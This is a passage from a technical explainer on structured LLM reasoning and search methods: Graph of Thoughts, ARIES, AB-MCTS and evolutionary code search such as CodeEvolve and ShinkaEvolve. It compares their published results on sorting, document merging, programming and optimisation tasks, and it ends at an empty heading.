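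Graph of Thoughts defines refinement as a loop from a thought to itself, so the rewritten text replaces the old text and the graph keeps no earlier version. *ARIES* (Gimenes, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as a new thought with an edge from the old one, which keeps both. In practice, Besta and colleagues do something similar in their sorting plan, which generates ten corrected lists as separate thoughts and keeps the best. This is safer than a loop because a correction can easily make a list worse.

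### A fixed plan and a record of the run

A person writes the plan, called the Graph of Operations, before the run starts. It lists the operations, their order and which outputs each one receives as input. During the run, the harness maintains the Graph Reasoning State, which records the operations completed so far and every thought with its score and validity.

Scores therefore determine which attempt the harness keeps, but not what it does next. If all five attempts at one part are bad, the harness keeps the least bad one and moves on. The sorting plan does not go back and re-sort a part after a merge fails. The framework can also express a tree search, but the plans that Besta and colleagues tested use selection and repair instead of backtracking.

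### Sorting a list in parts

The sorting task uses lists of digits from 0 to 9 with many repeats. GPT-3.5 can sort short lists, but on longer ones it loses track of how often each digit occurs. The plan for 32 digits has four stages:

1. The model splits the list into two halves of 16.
2. It sorts each half five times, and the harness keeps the best attempt at each.
3. It merges the two sorted halves ten times, and the harness keeps the best merge.
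4. It tries ten times to repair that merge, and the harness keeps the best repair.

This takes 31 replies from the model. Lists of 64 digits start as four parts and take 71 replies. Lists of 128 start as eight parts and take 151, with a round of repairs after every merge.

A short program does the scoring. For an input $a$ and an output $b$ of length $m$, the error is $X + Y$, with

$$X = \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} [\,b_i > b_{i+1}\,], \qquad Y = \sum_{d=0}^{9} \big|\,\text{count}_d(b) - \text{count}_d(a)\,\big|$$

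where the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $X$ counts neighbouring digits in the wrong order, and $Y$ counts missing and surplus digits. Take the input 3, 1, 2, 1, 3, 0, which sorts to 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3. If the model returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, every pair is in order, so $X = 0$, but a 1 is missing, so $Y = 1$ and the error is 1. If it returns 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, it has one 1 too few and one 2 too many, and the error is 2.

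The program needs only the unsorted input, and an error of zero means the list is correct. This gives the harness a perfect evaluator, which is rare outside tasks like this one.

Besta and colleagues print the full record of one run with 32 digits. It shows how much the result depended on that evaluator.

| Stage | Attempts | Fully correct | Errors in the attempt kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the first half | 5 | 1 | 0 |
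| Sort the second half | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Merge the halves | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Repair the merged list | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The harness passed two correct halves to the merging step, and all ten merges introduced errors. The best merge was missing only one digit, a 1. Eight of the ten repairs then made the list worse, one of them leaving it with ten errors. In the successful repair, the model wrote that eleven digits were missing when only one was, but still produced the right list. With one attempt per stage and no scores, this run would probably have ended with a wrong list.

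Gimenes and colleagues measured how often each operation succeeded in fixed plans of this kind. On lists of 32, a part came out correct 57% of the time and a merge 60% of the time, but an attempt to repair a faulty list succeeded only 12% of the time. If ten repairs were independent, at least one would succeed in

$$1 - 0.88^{10} \approx 72\%$$

of cases. On programming problems, repairs succeeded 29% of the time. Refinement in a graph is therefore often unreliable as a single step, and becomes useful when something can recognise the rare success.

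### How the graph compared with chains and trees

Besta and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPT-3.5 for budget reasons, with 100 inputs for each task except document merging, which had 50. They used a wide tree, with more candidates at each level, and a deep tree, with fewer candidates but more levels. They chose the number of thoughts so that the methods would cost roughly the same, but direct answers and single chains remained much cheaper. The table shows the results for sorting.

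| List length | Compared with | Reduction in median error | Cost of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | deep tree | negligible | similar |
| 64 | direct answer | about 83% | much higher |
| 64 | chain of thought | about 65% | much higher |
| 64 | deep tree | about 61% | similar |
| 128 | deep tree | about 69% | similar |
| 128 | wide tree | about 62% | over 31% lower |

The graph's advantage over the deep tree grew with the length of the list, which fits the idea that splitting helps most when the whole problem is too big to solve in one reply.

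But the graph and the trees differed in more than how their thoughts connected. *Framework of Thoughts* (Fricke, Malberg and Groh, 2026) describes the sorting tree as never splitting the list. The model sorts the whole list several times, the harness keeps the best attempt, and the model then tries to correct it over several rounds. This makes the tree a refinement loop with selection. Besta and colleagues attribute the graph's advantage to splitting a task, solving the parts and merging the results. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the smaller parts from the effect of how the graph combines them.

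It also leaves out an important baseline. Besta and colleagues ran self-consistency but omitted the results because, they said, those results added no relevant insight. A best-of-n test that used the same program as evaluator and as much computation as the graph would have shown whether the gain over a single chain came from the structure or from the extra computation.

Fricke and colleagues reran the tree and the graph on 50 lists of 128 digits, also with GPT-3.5. The tree averaged 18.4 errors per list at a cost of 15.9 cents, and the graph averaged 12.7 errors at 5.0 cents. The graph was again better and cheaper, though its lists were still far from sorted. It made only 31% fewer errors than the tree, half the original margin, but the cost saving rose to 69%. Some of the difference from the original results may come from the tree's settings or from comparing averages with medians.

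### When the parts contain mistakes

In a survey of chains, trees and graphs, Besta and colleagues say that aggregation usually serves either to assemble the results of separate subtasks, as in sorting, or to produce something better than any of the inputs, as when a model combines several drafts of one document. The purpose affects whether merging can repair errors. A digit lost from one part of a list can't be recovered from the other parts, because they don't overlap, but a clause missing from one draft may survive in another.

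Set intersection, in which the model must find the numbers that two sets share, also assembles separate results. The model splits the second set, compares each part with the whole first set, and joins the answers. Nothing gets lost by splitting, because

$$A \cap (B_1 \cup B_2) = (A \cap B_1) \cup (A \cap B_2)$$

In the published example, all ten attempts to join two short lists by appending one to the other were correct, whereas every merge in the sorting example failed. Gimenes and colleagues found the same contrast, with merges always succeeding on set intersection. Besta and colleagues report fewer errors than with any of their baselines at sizes of 32, 64 and 128.

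An error in a part can pass through such a merge. In keyword counting, the model splits a text into passages, counts how often each passage names each country, and adds up the counts. In the published example, the model counted each of four passages ten times. All ten counts of the first passage missed at least one mention of Argentina, and all ten counts of the second missed a mention of Italy. The harness kept the best attempt for each passage and the model added the counts correctly, but the final answer still missed those two mentions.

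The harness checked the merged counts and could have asked for a correction, but it checked them only against the two sets of counts that had gone into the merge, and they were correct by that test. The prompt for correcting a merge also leaves out the text, so the model could not have found the missing mentions. In sorting, the repair prompt includes the original unsorted list, so a late repair can restore a digit that disappeared earlier. A repair can fix only mistakes made in the last step unless its prompt includes the original material.

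Keyword counting and set intersection have another problem as tests. Each thought is scored by its distance from the correct answer, so the harness uses that answer to select among attempts. In the second passage, seven of the ten counts were identical, with four errors each, and the harness picked the one count with a single error. A user without the correct counts might well have taken a majority vote and kept the four errors. The comparison between graphs and trees may still be fair if both used the same scores, but the absolute results are better than the method would achieve on a text whose correct counts are unknown.

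Disagreement between attempts can also help to locate a mistake. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) describes a system that turns several sampled chains into graphs and looks for steps on which they conflict. A verifier decides which side is right, and the model then recomputes only the rejected step and the steps that depend on it. The prompt rules out the rejected claim as a premise and describes the remaining steps as unrefuted but not guaranteed to be true. This is more precise than asking a model to merge the best of several answers, because the prompt identifies the claim to leave out. But the method works only when the chains disagree. In the first passage of the counting example, none of the ten attempts had the right number for Argentina.

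### Merging documents

Document merging comes closest to refining a piece of prose. The model receives four overlapping non-disclosure agreements and has to write a single one that keeps the information and removes the repetition. The plan has three stages:

1. The model merges the four agreements five times, and the harness keeps the three best versions.
2. The model combines those three versions into one, five times. The harness keeps the best version from either stage.
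3. The model tries ten times to improve that version, and the harness keeps the best result.

No program can check the result, so the model scores each version from 0 to 10 for redundancy and for retained information, with 10 the best score for both. It does this three times, and the harness averages each set of scores and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The harmonic mean is low if either average is low, which penalises a version that keeps everything by repeating it.

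In the example Besta and colleagues print, the best version after the first stage scored 6.87 and was little more than the four agreements one after another. The model then made five attempts to combine the three best versions, but all scored between 5.62 and 6.60, so the harness discarded them. The three versions were nearly the same, which left the model with few separate strengths to combine. In the last stage, two of the ten attempts at improvement beat 6.87, one tied with it and seven scored lower, and the best scored 7.78.

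In this run, the gain came from refinement with selection. Combining versions, the operation that distinguishes a graph from a tree, contributed nothing. One run may not be typical, however. Over the 50 test inputs, the graph scored higher than the baselines, but the effect of combining versions is unknown because there was no comparison with a plan that skips the second stage.

The winning text also has faults that the score hardly reflects. One of the original agreements exempts information that is already public or that the recipient already knew. The final version omits this clause and the duty to return or destroy confidential material on request. The originals set penalties of \$200,000, \$280,000 and \$295,000, but the final version includes only the first two. It also names the governing law twice. One of the three evaluations mentioned the missing exemptions and gave 8 for retained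 information, while the other two gave 10.

The evaluator was also inconsistent. It gave the version that scored 6.87 redundancy scores of 5, 8 and 3. The 8, which is close to "no redundancy", came with an explanation that the introductory sections repeated themselves several times. Averaging three scores reduces this noise, but it doesn't help when the model misses the same omission most of the time. Repeatedly selecting for such a score could make the text shorter and smoother while removing content.

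### Latency and volume

Besta and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer graphs. They compare structures by latency, the number of steps from the start to the final thought, and volume, the number of earlier thoughts with a path to the final thought. The middle columns give their results for $N$ thoughts in total and a branching factor of $k$, and the last column works out a small example for each structure.

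| Structure | Latency | Volume | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | $N$ | $N$ | 46 thoughts in a line: latency 45, volume 45 |
| Self-consistency | $N/k$ | $N/k$ | 5 chains of 9 thoughts from one start: latency 9, volume 9 |
| Tree of Thoughts | $\log_k N$ | $O(\log_k N)$ | binary tree of 31 thoughts: latency 4, volume 4 |
| Graph of Thoughts | $\log_k N$ | $N$ | the same tree with 15 merging thoughts: latency 8, volume 45 |

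In a chain, the final thought can draw on every earlier one, but the thoughts must be generated one after another. A tree takes fewer sequential steps, but each of its final thoughts draws on only a single path. The graph branches out as a tree and then merges the branches through a mirrored tree, so the last thought draws on all the others after only a few steps.

This result depends on several simplifications, including that each thought takes the same time and that the harness can generate any number of thoughts at once. In practice, thoughts differ in length. When sorting a list of 128 digits, a reply that sorts one part contains 16 digits, while the final merge contains 128. Fricke and colleagues found that switching from one call at a time to parallel calls cut the time to sort such a list from 259 seconds to 30 for the graph and from 452 to 39 for the tree. The tree gained slightly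 more because it also generates many candidates in each round.

The volume in the table is calculated as if every thought fed into the result, but the actual plans discard most of them. In the plan for 32 digits, only four of the 31 replies lead to the final repaired list: the split, the best version of each half and the best merge. In the plan for 128 digits, 22 of the 151 replies do.

Volume also measures only possible influence, so a thought with a serious mistake adds as much to it as a correct one. A single chain has the largest volume in the table, yet chains did worse than graphs in the experiments. The work of Cheng and colleagues on wrong drafts shows that earlier text can lower accuracy simply by being in the prompt. The final call receives only its parent thoughts, so it can't use anything they left out, even though earlier thoughts also count towards its volume.

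### Automating and tuning the graph

Graph of Thoughts requires a task that divides into parts the model can solve separately. Besta and colleagues recommend splitting the task until the model can solve each part correctly with a single prompt most of the time. Many text revisions don't divide this way, since changing the argument in one section may require changes in all the others. Splitting also adds to the total prompt length. In the keyword task, the prompt for each passage repeats the worked examples, although shorter examples reduce the added length.

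A person also has to decide how to divide the task, what order to run the operations in, and how many attempts to make at each. Three projects tried to automate some of these decisions.

#### Tuning a fixed plan

Fricke and colleagues point out that untuned settings make comparisons hard to interpret, because one method may beat another through a better structure or just luckier settings. Their software searches for better settings and prompts while limiting cost, so a method can't improve merely by spending more.

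The gains were small. Errors on 128 digits fell from 12.7 to 12.1 for the graph and from 18.4 to 18.2 for the tree. In document merging, a new prompt for the improvement step raised the graph's score from 8.4 to 8.8. For sorting, the search cut the attempts at sorting each part from five to two, raised the attempts at each merge from ten to 13, and added a second round of repairs. This shift toward the later stages agrees with the example run, where merging was the weak point. The search for the sorting graph cost about \$12 with stored results reused, and would have cost about \$136 otherwise.

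The software also lets an operation change the rest of the plan during a run. An operation may add or remove later steps only if those steps depend on it alone, which prevents two parallel operations from rewriting the same part of the graph. But Fricke and colleagues tested only static graph plans and left fully automatic plans to future work. Their results show that tuning and reuse save money, but they did not test whether changing the plan during a run gives better answers.

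#### A model that chooses the next operation

In ARIES, one model acts as a controller and a second carries out its decisions. At each step, the controller receives a list of possible operations, the current graph and the history of earlier actions. It describes what has happened and how well the strategy is working, then picks an operation and the thoughts to apply it to. Gimenes and colleagues query it five times per step and take the most common choice. Unlike a system following a fixed plan, ARIES can respond to a failed part by going back to repair it before merging.

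The main tests used Llama 3.1 405B in both roles. The fixed plans in the table are three versions produced by an automatic search for good settings.

| Task | Direct answer | Fixed graph plans | ARIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (HumanEval), solved | 77.4% | 60.1–67.5% | 89.0% |
| Sorting 32 digits, average errors | 0.60 | 0.28–0.82 | 0.22 |
| Sorting 64 digits, average errors | 5.07 | 2.22–3.46 | 9.15 |
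| Sorting 128 digits, average errors | 12.75 | 12.65–18.65 | 32.74 |

On the programming problems, every fixed plan did worse than asking for the program directly. Most of these are short functions, so splitting them into subfunctions probably adds ways to fail without making the work much easier. ARIES did better than both the fixed plans and the direct request, but it also received feedback from tests, which the direct request didn't. Gimenes and colleagues count 5.3 model calls per problem, which probably leaves some calls out, since a single step takes five votes and at least one more call to write code.

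ARIES failed badly on longer lists. Merging decisions accounted for 86% of the controller's errors at 64 digits and 68% at 128, a length that requires several levels of merging. A smaller controller was weaker even on short lists. With Llama 3.1 70B in both roles, ARIES made 1.29 errors on 32 digits, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for the fixed plans.

The first column of the table matters for Graph of Thoughts in general, because at 128 digits one direct answer from Llama 405B was about as accurate as the best fixed plan. With GPT-3.5, however, Besta and colleagues had found that the graph's lead grew with the length of the list. The search for fixed plans penalised extra calls, so a graph that used more of them might have done better. Still, a graph designed around one model's weaknesses may not help a stronger model much.

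#### A trained agent that builds the graph

In *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts*, Riesen and von Niederhäusern (2026) use a small neural network instead of a language model as the controller. They trained it by reinforcement learning to build the graph one layer at a time. At each step it can add a layer of one operation (such as splitting or merging), remove the last layer, or stop. Its inputs are the problem size, the size of the current parts, the graph so far and whether the last output was valid.

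Removing a layer is a form of backtracking. During training, the agent gains 15 points for removing a layer whose output failed its check, loses 10 for removing any other layer, and gains 100 for a correct final answer. As in depth-first search, the agent therefore needs a reliable check on intermediate results to learn when to go back.

Riesen and von Niederhäusern simulated GPT-3.5 to avoid the cost of millions of model calls. They prompted the real model 100 times for each operation and input size, recorded how often it was right, and replaced every call with a random draw that succeeded at that rate. They trained agents for adding up lists, sorting, set intersection, keyword counting and document merging. On average, the agents solved 94% of the problems at the sizes they had trained on, and 75% across all sizes, including larger ones. The agents used more operations on larger problems,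 even at sizes not included in training.

Both the training and these scores come from the simulation, where each attempt is independent of the last. Real attempts often repeat the same mistake, as when GPT-3.5 gave the same wrong count seven times out of ten, so an agent trained on independent attempts would overestimate how much retrying helps.

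## Searching over complete drafts

Search can help even when a task doesn't divide into parts, because the harness can store whole drafts and choose which one the model revises next. Each node in the tree is a complete answer, and each edge is a revision. Yao and colleagues tried something close to this in a writing experiment.

### The creative-writing experiment

For each of 100 sets of four random sentences, GPT-4 had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending in one of the sentences. Since the task has no single correct answer, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each passage's coherence from 1 to 10 five times and averaged the ratings. The five ratings of a passage had a standard deviation of about 0.56.

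The tree had two levels. At the first, GPT-4 wrote five plans and voted five times to choose the best one. At the second, it wrote five passages from that plan and voted five times to choose the best passage, so this level was already a choice among complete drafts.

As an alternative, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 refine a passage in a loop of at most five rounds. In each round, GPT-4 received the four sentences and the latest passage, and rewrote the passage unless it judged it already "perfectly coherent". They tried starting the loop from a direct answer and from the tree's final passage.

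| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-4 after refinement | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6.19 | 7.67 | 4.47 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 6.93 | not reported | 5.16 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 7.56 | 7.91 | 6.62 |

Refinement added 1.48 points to the score of a direct answer but only 0.35 to that of the tree's passage. Refined direct answers scored slightly higher than the tree's unrefined passages, although refinement makes at most five rewrites and the tree needs 20 replies (ten candidates and ten votes). But in the Game of 24, the tree did far better than refinement, probably because a weak passage, unlike a wrong equation, usually contains something worth keeping.

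These scores may overstate the benefit of refinement, though. GPT-4 rewrote each passage until it judged the text coherent, and GPT-4 also gave the final coherence scores, so the passages were refined to meet almost the same standard used to grade them. Some of the researchers also compared passages blind, but only those from chain-of-thought and unrefined tree-of-thought. They preferred the tree-of-thought passage in 41 of 100 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the other 38 similar. Whether people would also prefer the refined passages is unknown.

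Yao and colleagues suggest treating refinement as a third way to generate thoughts, alongside sampling them independently and proposing them in a list. A refined thought replaces its parent instead of extending the path, which changes what an edge in the tree means. In their experiment, they refined only after the tree search had finished, but later systems use refinement to grow the tree.

### Trees of whole answers

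In their survey of tree search, Wei and colleagues use the term terminal-state nodes for nodes that each hold a complete answer, and name two methods that use them for mathematics, LLaMA-Berry and MCTSr. The search looks for the best node rather than the best path to an answer. Wei and colleagues note that these coarse nodes keep the tree small but make the feedback less precise, since one score covers an entire solution.

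Complete drafts are often easier to check than fragments, and a search over them always has a draft to submit. By contrast, the tree methods that Mahila and colleagues tested often reached no answer.

Inoue, Misaki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wider or Deeper?* that two familiar methods are special cases of this tree. Best-of-n, which they call repeated sampling, only adds children to the root, so its tree has a depth of one. Sequential refinement always extends the newest draft, so its tree has a width of one. Standard Monte Carlo tree search lies between them, but gives each node a fixed number of children. With five children per node, the setting they tested, a budget of 128 calls divides as follows.

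| Method | Fresh drafts | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 128 | 0 |
| Sequential refinement | 1 | 127 |
| Standard Monte Carlo tree search, five children per node | 5 | 123 |

If all five fresh drafts rest on the same wrong idea, the standard search uses its other 123 calls to revise that idea. Increasing the number of children would help on such problems but would waste calls on problems where a good first draft needs several rounds of repair. The right number depends on the problem, and nobody knows it in advance.

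### Choosing between a new draft and a revision

Inoue and colleagues' method, Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search (AB-MCTS), does not fix the number of children per node. Besides its existing children, every node has an option labelled GEN for generating another child. The harness adds one answer per round.

1. It starts at the root and considers the GEN option and each existing child.
2. For each option, it estimates a probability distribution for the score of the answer that would result from choosing it, and draws one random score from each distribution.
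3. If an existing child has the highest draw, the harness moves to that child and repeats step 2 there.
4. If GEN has the highest draw, or the node has no children yet, the harness calls the model. At the root, the model writes a fresh answer from the task description. Anywhere else, it revises the answer at that node, using feedback such as test results.
5. The harness scores the new answer and adds the score to the records of all the nodes above it.

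After the last round, the harness returns the best answer in the tree, usually the one with the highest score. Thompson sampling means drawing random scores and following the highest draw. It favours options that have done well but can also pick options about which little is known.

The distributions in the main version, AB-MCTS-M, come from a simple statistical model. Let $r$ be the score of an answer below child $j$, counting the child itself. The model assumes

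$$r = \alpha_j + \sigma_y\,\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha_j = \mu_\alpha + \sigma_\alpha\,\varepsilon_j$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_j$ are standard normal random numbers. The term $\alpha_j$ is the typical quality of answers that descend from child $j$, and $\sigma_y$ is how much those answers vary. The average quality across children is $\mu_\alpha$, and $\sigma_\alpha$ is how much the children differ from one another. The GEN option has no scores of its own, so its quality could be anything that $\mu_\alpha$ and $\sigma_\alpha$ allow. That makes it the most uncertain option, which is why the harness keeps trying it.

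Suppose for simplicity that these quantities are known, with $\mu_\alpha = 0.5$, $\sigma_\alpha = 0.2$ and $\sigma_y = 0.1$. The first draft and its two revisions average 0.7, and a second draft and its one revision average 0.3. The next score would then have these distributions:

| Option at the root | Expected score | Standard deviation | Chance of the highest draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with the first draft | 0.68 | 0.11 | about 76% |
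| Write a fresh draft | 0.50 | 0.22 | about 23% |
| Continue with the second draft | 0.32 | 0.12 | about 1% |

If the first draft and its revisions had also averaged 0.3, a fresh draft would win about two draws in three. In the real method, the harness estimates all three quantities from the scores so far, so poor results everywhere also lower the score it predicts for a fresh draft.

This makes backtracking gradual. Unlike in the depth-first search of Yao and colleagues, no single evaluation permanently rules out a draft. A promising draft whose revisions keep scoring badly becomes less and less likely to be sampled, but the harness can still return to it hundreds of calls later.

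A second version, AB-MCTS-A, uses less computation. At each node, it groups all existing children into one option for continuing and compares this option with GEN, without sharing information between the two. One variant describes each option with a beta distribution, which is standard for quantities between 0 and 1. After scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the distribution's parameters are $0.5 + \sum r_n$ and $0.5 + \sum (1 - r_n)$. The other variant uses normal distributions.

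### AB-MCTS compared with fixed shapes

Inoue and colleagues gave every method 128 model calls per problem, and each call produced a complete program. On LiveCodeBench and CodeContest, which are sets of competitive programming problems, the search could use only the public tests, and a problem counted as solved if the chosen program passed all the hidden tests. In ARC-AGI, the model has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and write a program that applies it. The search scored each program by the share of example pairs it got right, and a problem counted as solved if either of two submissions was correct. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

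| Method | LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | CodeContest, GPT-4o | CodeContest, DeepSeek-V3 | ARC-AGI, GPT-4o | ARC-AGI, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 37.8 | 37.9 | 43.2 | 15.0 | 18.6 |
| Sequential refinement | 37.8 | 30.1 | 41.6 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Standard Monte Carlo tree search | 36.7 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| AB-MCTS-M | 38.9 | 40.6 | 44.6 | 12.3 | 16.0 |
| AB-MCTS-A, normal | 39.1 | 40.2 | 43.4 | 13.0 | 18.3 |
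| AB-MCTS-A, beta | 38.7 | 40.4 | 44.8 | 14.0 | 16.6 |

On LiveCodeBench with DeepSeek-V3, standard tree search scored highest at 43.2%, followed by AB-MCTS-M at 43.0%. Across the programming problems, the three versions of AB-MCTS beat best-of-n by 0.2 to 2.7 points. These gains are modest, and the comparison is based on the number of calls, not tokens. A revision call uses more tokens than a fresh attempt because it includes the earlier program and its feedback. Best-of-n can also run all its attempts at once.

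On ARC-AGI, best-of-n outperformed every tree search at 128 calls. Sequential refinement solved just over half as many problems as best-of-n, probably because a program built on the wrong rule has little worth repairing. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that models explore less when their earlier answers are in the prompt. With DeepSeek-V3 and up to 512 calls, AB-MCTS finished ahead of best-of-n, which began to level off between 200 and 500 calls while AB-MCTS kept improving. Adaptive branching may therefore help mainly when the budget is large enough that new drafts mostly repeat earlier ones.

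The method's main strength is that people can use it without knowing in advance which shape suits a problem. Inoue and colleagues also tested it on three Kaggle machine-learning competitions from the benchmark MLE-Bench, and a different simpler method did best on each: sequential refinement had the lowest error at predicting properties of transparent conductors (0.059), standard tree search had the lowest error at identifying authors of horror stories (0.45), and best-of-n was the most accurate at predicting which requests for free pizza would succeed (0.72). AB-MCTS-M scored 0.060, 0.38 and 0.72, making it a close second on the first, the best on the second and tied for best on the third. They ran each method only once because each candidate program could take up to an hour on a GPU.

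#### Several models in one tree

The same sampling procedure can choose which model writes the next answer. Inoue and colleagues tested this on 120 problems from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, with 250 calls per problem. With OpenAI's o4-mini alone, best-of-n found a correct program for 23% of the problems and AB-MCTS found one for 27.5%, a difference of about five problems. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 raised the AB-MCTS figure above 30%.

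In one case that no single model solved, o4-mini wrote a wrong program and DeepSeek-R1 corrected it. Wrong drafts lowered accuracy in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but they can also contain a usable idea, particularly when a test exposes the fault.

A search must select a correct program as well as find one. When Inoue and colleagues had to submit two answers per problem, picked by a simple method that favoured high scores and later programs, the success rate fell from over 30% to 19.2%. Many programs that fit all the examples still implement the wrong rule, and the search has no further information to distinguish them from correct ones.

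### Returning to earlier programs

Programs suit this kind of search because a computer can run and score every version. Researchers often describe the search as evolution. The harness keeps a population of complete programs, picks one as the parent, asks the model to change it, scores the result and adds it to the population. Google DeepMind introduced the best-known system, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's loop this way and stresses that all the discovery happens while the model is in use, without training it on the problem.

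AlphaEvolve's code is not public. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CodeEvolve*, describe an open system of the same kind in detail. Each program except the first ones has one parent, so the population forms a forest, a set of separate trees. When refining, the harness picks a parent $S$ with probability

$$\Pr(S) = \frac{1/\text{rank}(S)}{\sum_{S'} 1/\text{rank}(S')}$$

where the best program has rank 1. In a population of ten, the best program is the parent 34% of the time, the second-best 17% and the worst 3%. The harness thus goes back to older and weaker versions as a matter of routine, without waiting for the current line to fail.

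The prompt for a refinement contains the parent, the instructions that produced it and, in the recommended settings, its three to five nearest ancestors. Assumpção and colleagues include the ancestors to encourage small, targeted changes. In a second, exploratory mode, the harness picks a program at random, has another model rewrite the instructions, and omits the ancestors so that they don't constrain the new line of development. By default, 20% of the steps start out in this mode, and the share rises temporarily when the best score stops improving.

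The harness keeps its programs varied in two other ways. It runs several populations separately and occasionally copies good programs from one to the next, but never a population's best program. It also archives the best program in each of many categories, such as programs with similar running times, so a slow program with an unusual approach can survive even if faster ones score higher.

### Several earlier programs in one prompt

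All the searches so far can return to any draft, but each revision starts from a single one. A call that receives several earlier drafts is the counterpart of a merging step in a graph. *EvoMaestro* (2026) gives the usual terms, which are mutation when the model edits one parent and crossover when it combines ideas from two or more parents into a new program.

One reason to show a model several programs is that repeated mutation tends to return to earlier program structures. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models repeatedly mutate programs in a small special-purpose language. They deliberately left out selection, so no result was discarded for a low score. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared, and most of the remaining variation came from swapping individual values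 within the same template. A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program, did not converge in a comparable way. Because there was no selection, the experiment shows the models' own tendency and not how a complete evolutionary system behaves.

Systems differ in how they use additional parents. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a crossover step in which the harness draws a second program from its archive and asks the model to combine the two. To filter out repetition, the system also compares each new program's vector with those of existing programs. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, another model judges whether the difference is meaningful.

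CodeEvolve instead has the model edit one program by replacing specified passages, and includes two or three other programs in the prompt as inspiration. Assumpção and colleagues chose this design because merging matching regions of two different programs into one edit is highly error-prone. CodeEvolve records only the edited program as the parent, but in the terms of Graph of Thoughts the inspirations are parents too, so the search builds a graph.

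Evolution also limits the damage from a bad merge. In Besta and colleagues' fixed sorting plan, a failed merge leaves the next stage with a faulty list. In an evolving population, the merged program competes with its parents, which remain available, so a poor combination wastes one call and one evaluation.

#### What an ablation can show about extra parents

Most results for evolutionary systems don't show whether the additional parents helped, because the systems combine many components. Assumpção and colleagues ran ablations, removing components one at a time. Their most detailed results are for the problem of placing 32 circles in a unit square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. They ran each configuration three times, always with the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B. The target to beat was AlphaEvolve's reported result of 2.93794.

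| Configuration | Other programs in the prompt | Ancestors in the prompt | Beat AlphaEvolve's result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestors only | none | yes | no |
| Inspirations only | 2 or 3 | none | yes |
| Both | yes | yes | yes, with fewer evaluations |

This is direct evidence that several parents can help, because the history of one line of development was not enough by itself, while programs from other lines were. But the system's best packing with this model scored 2.93956 in the main comparison, only 0.06% more than AlphaEvolve's. Small improvements can matter in optimisation, but a threshold like this reduces a difference of a fraction of a percent to a yes or a no.

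The ablation also doesn't show how the inspirations help. The model might combine ideas from several programs, or the additional programs might just vary the prompt enough to stop the model from repeating itself. In Li and Li's experiment, unrelated failed proofs helped Qwen even though they contained nothing to merge. Running CodeEvolve with irrelevant programs in place of the inspirations would help separate the two explanations, but Assumpção and colleagues report no such test.

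The full system scored higher on average, and needed fewer evaluations, than one that repeatedly prompted the model with the initial program and no others. With equal settings and budgets, it also found the best solution on six of nine problems when compared with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, another open system inspired by AlphaEvolve.

### Simpler searches with the same budget

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether such complex search methods are necessary. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods, best-of-n and sequential conditioned sampling, on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. Sequential conditioned sampling generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, and asks for a new batch. Each new batch has several parents, but the method doesn't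 select them by score or keep a tree it can return to. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models, the same instructions and \$20 per problem.

Sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and best-of-n did so on four. The two simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they could run many programs in parallel. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may have affected individual results.

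Comparing the two simple methods also gives a rough test of how much earlier drafts in the prompt help, since only one method includes them. At equal cost, the method that includes earlier programs had a small advantage on the mathematical problems, finding a better result on four, the same on three and a worse one on two.

The difference was larger in machine learning, where each method had 24 hours for each of ten Kaggle competitions. Gideoni and colleagues also ran AIDE, a system designed for such competitions. Sequential conditioned sampling scored better than best-of-n in seven of the ten and better than AIDE in six. It would have won a silver or gold medal in five competitions, compared with three each for AIDE and best-of-n. Building on earlier programs clearly helped here, but a more elaborate search did not add much.

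Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimisation tasks, with 50 programs per method. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve's practice of sometimes editing parts of a file instead of rewriting it may be inefficient when the number of programs is small. Its strictly sequential search may also commit to a poor line of development early, the same weakness as in a single chain.

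The hints in the prompt and the formulation of the problem often mattered more than the search method. With ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt, which contains expert hints about packing circles, all three runs reached the known result for 26 circles. With a plain description of the problem, only one of three did. On an inequality about functions, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem so that the search covered more functions, every method reached 0.3482. A comparison between two systems can therefore mislead if one has better hints or an easier formulation.

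These results fit poorly with the large gains that Assumpção and colleagues report over ShinkaEvolve. On the 26-circle problem, ShinkaEvolve's best result was 2.616 in their tests with Qwen3-Coder-30B and 2.63598 in the tests with Gemini 2.5. The ranking of search methods may well depend on the model, and a stronger model may benefit less from the harness. The two studies also used different budgets and prompts, so comparing them can't settle the question.

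#### Scores that depend on luck

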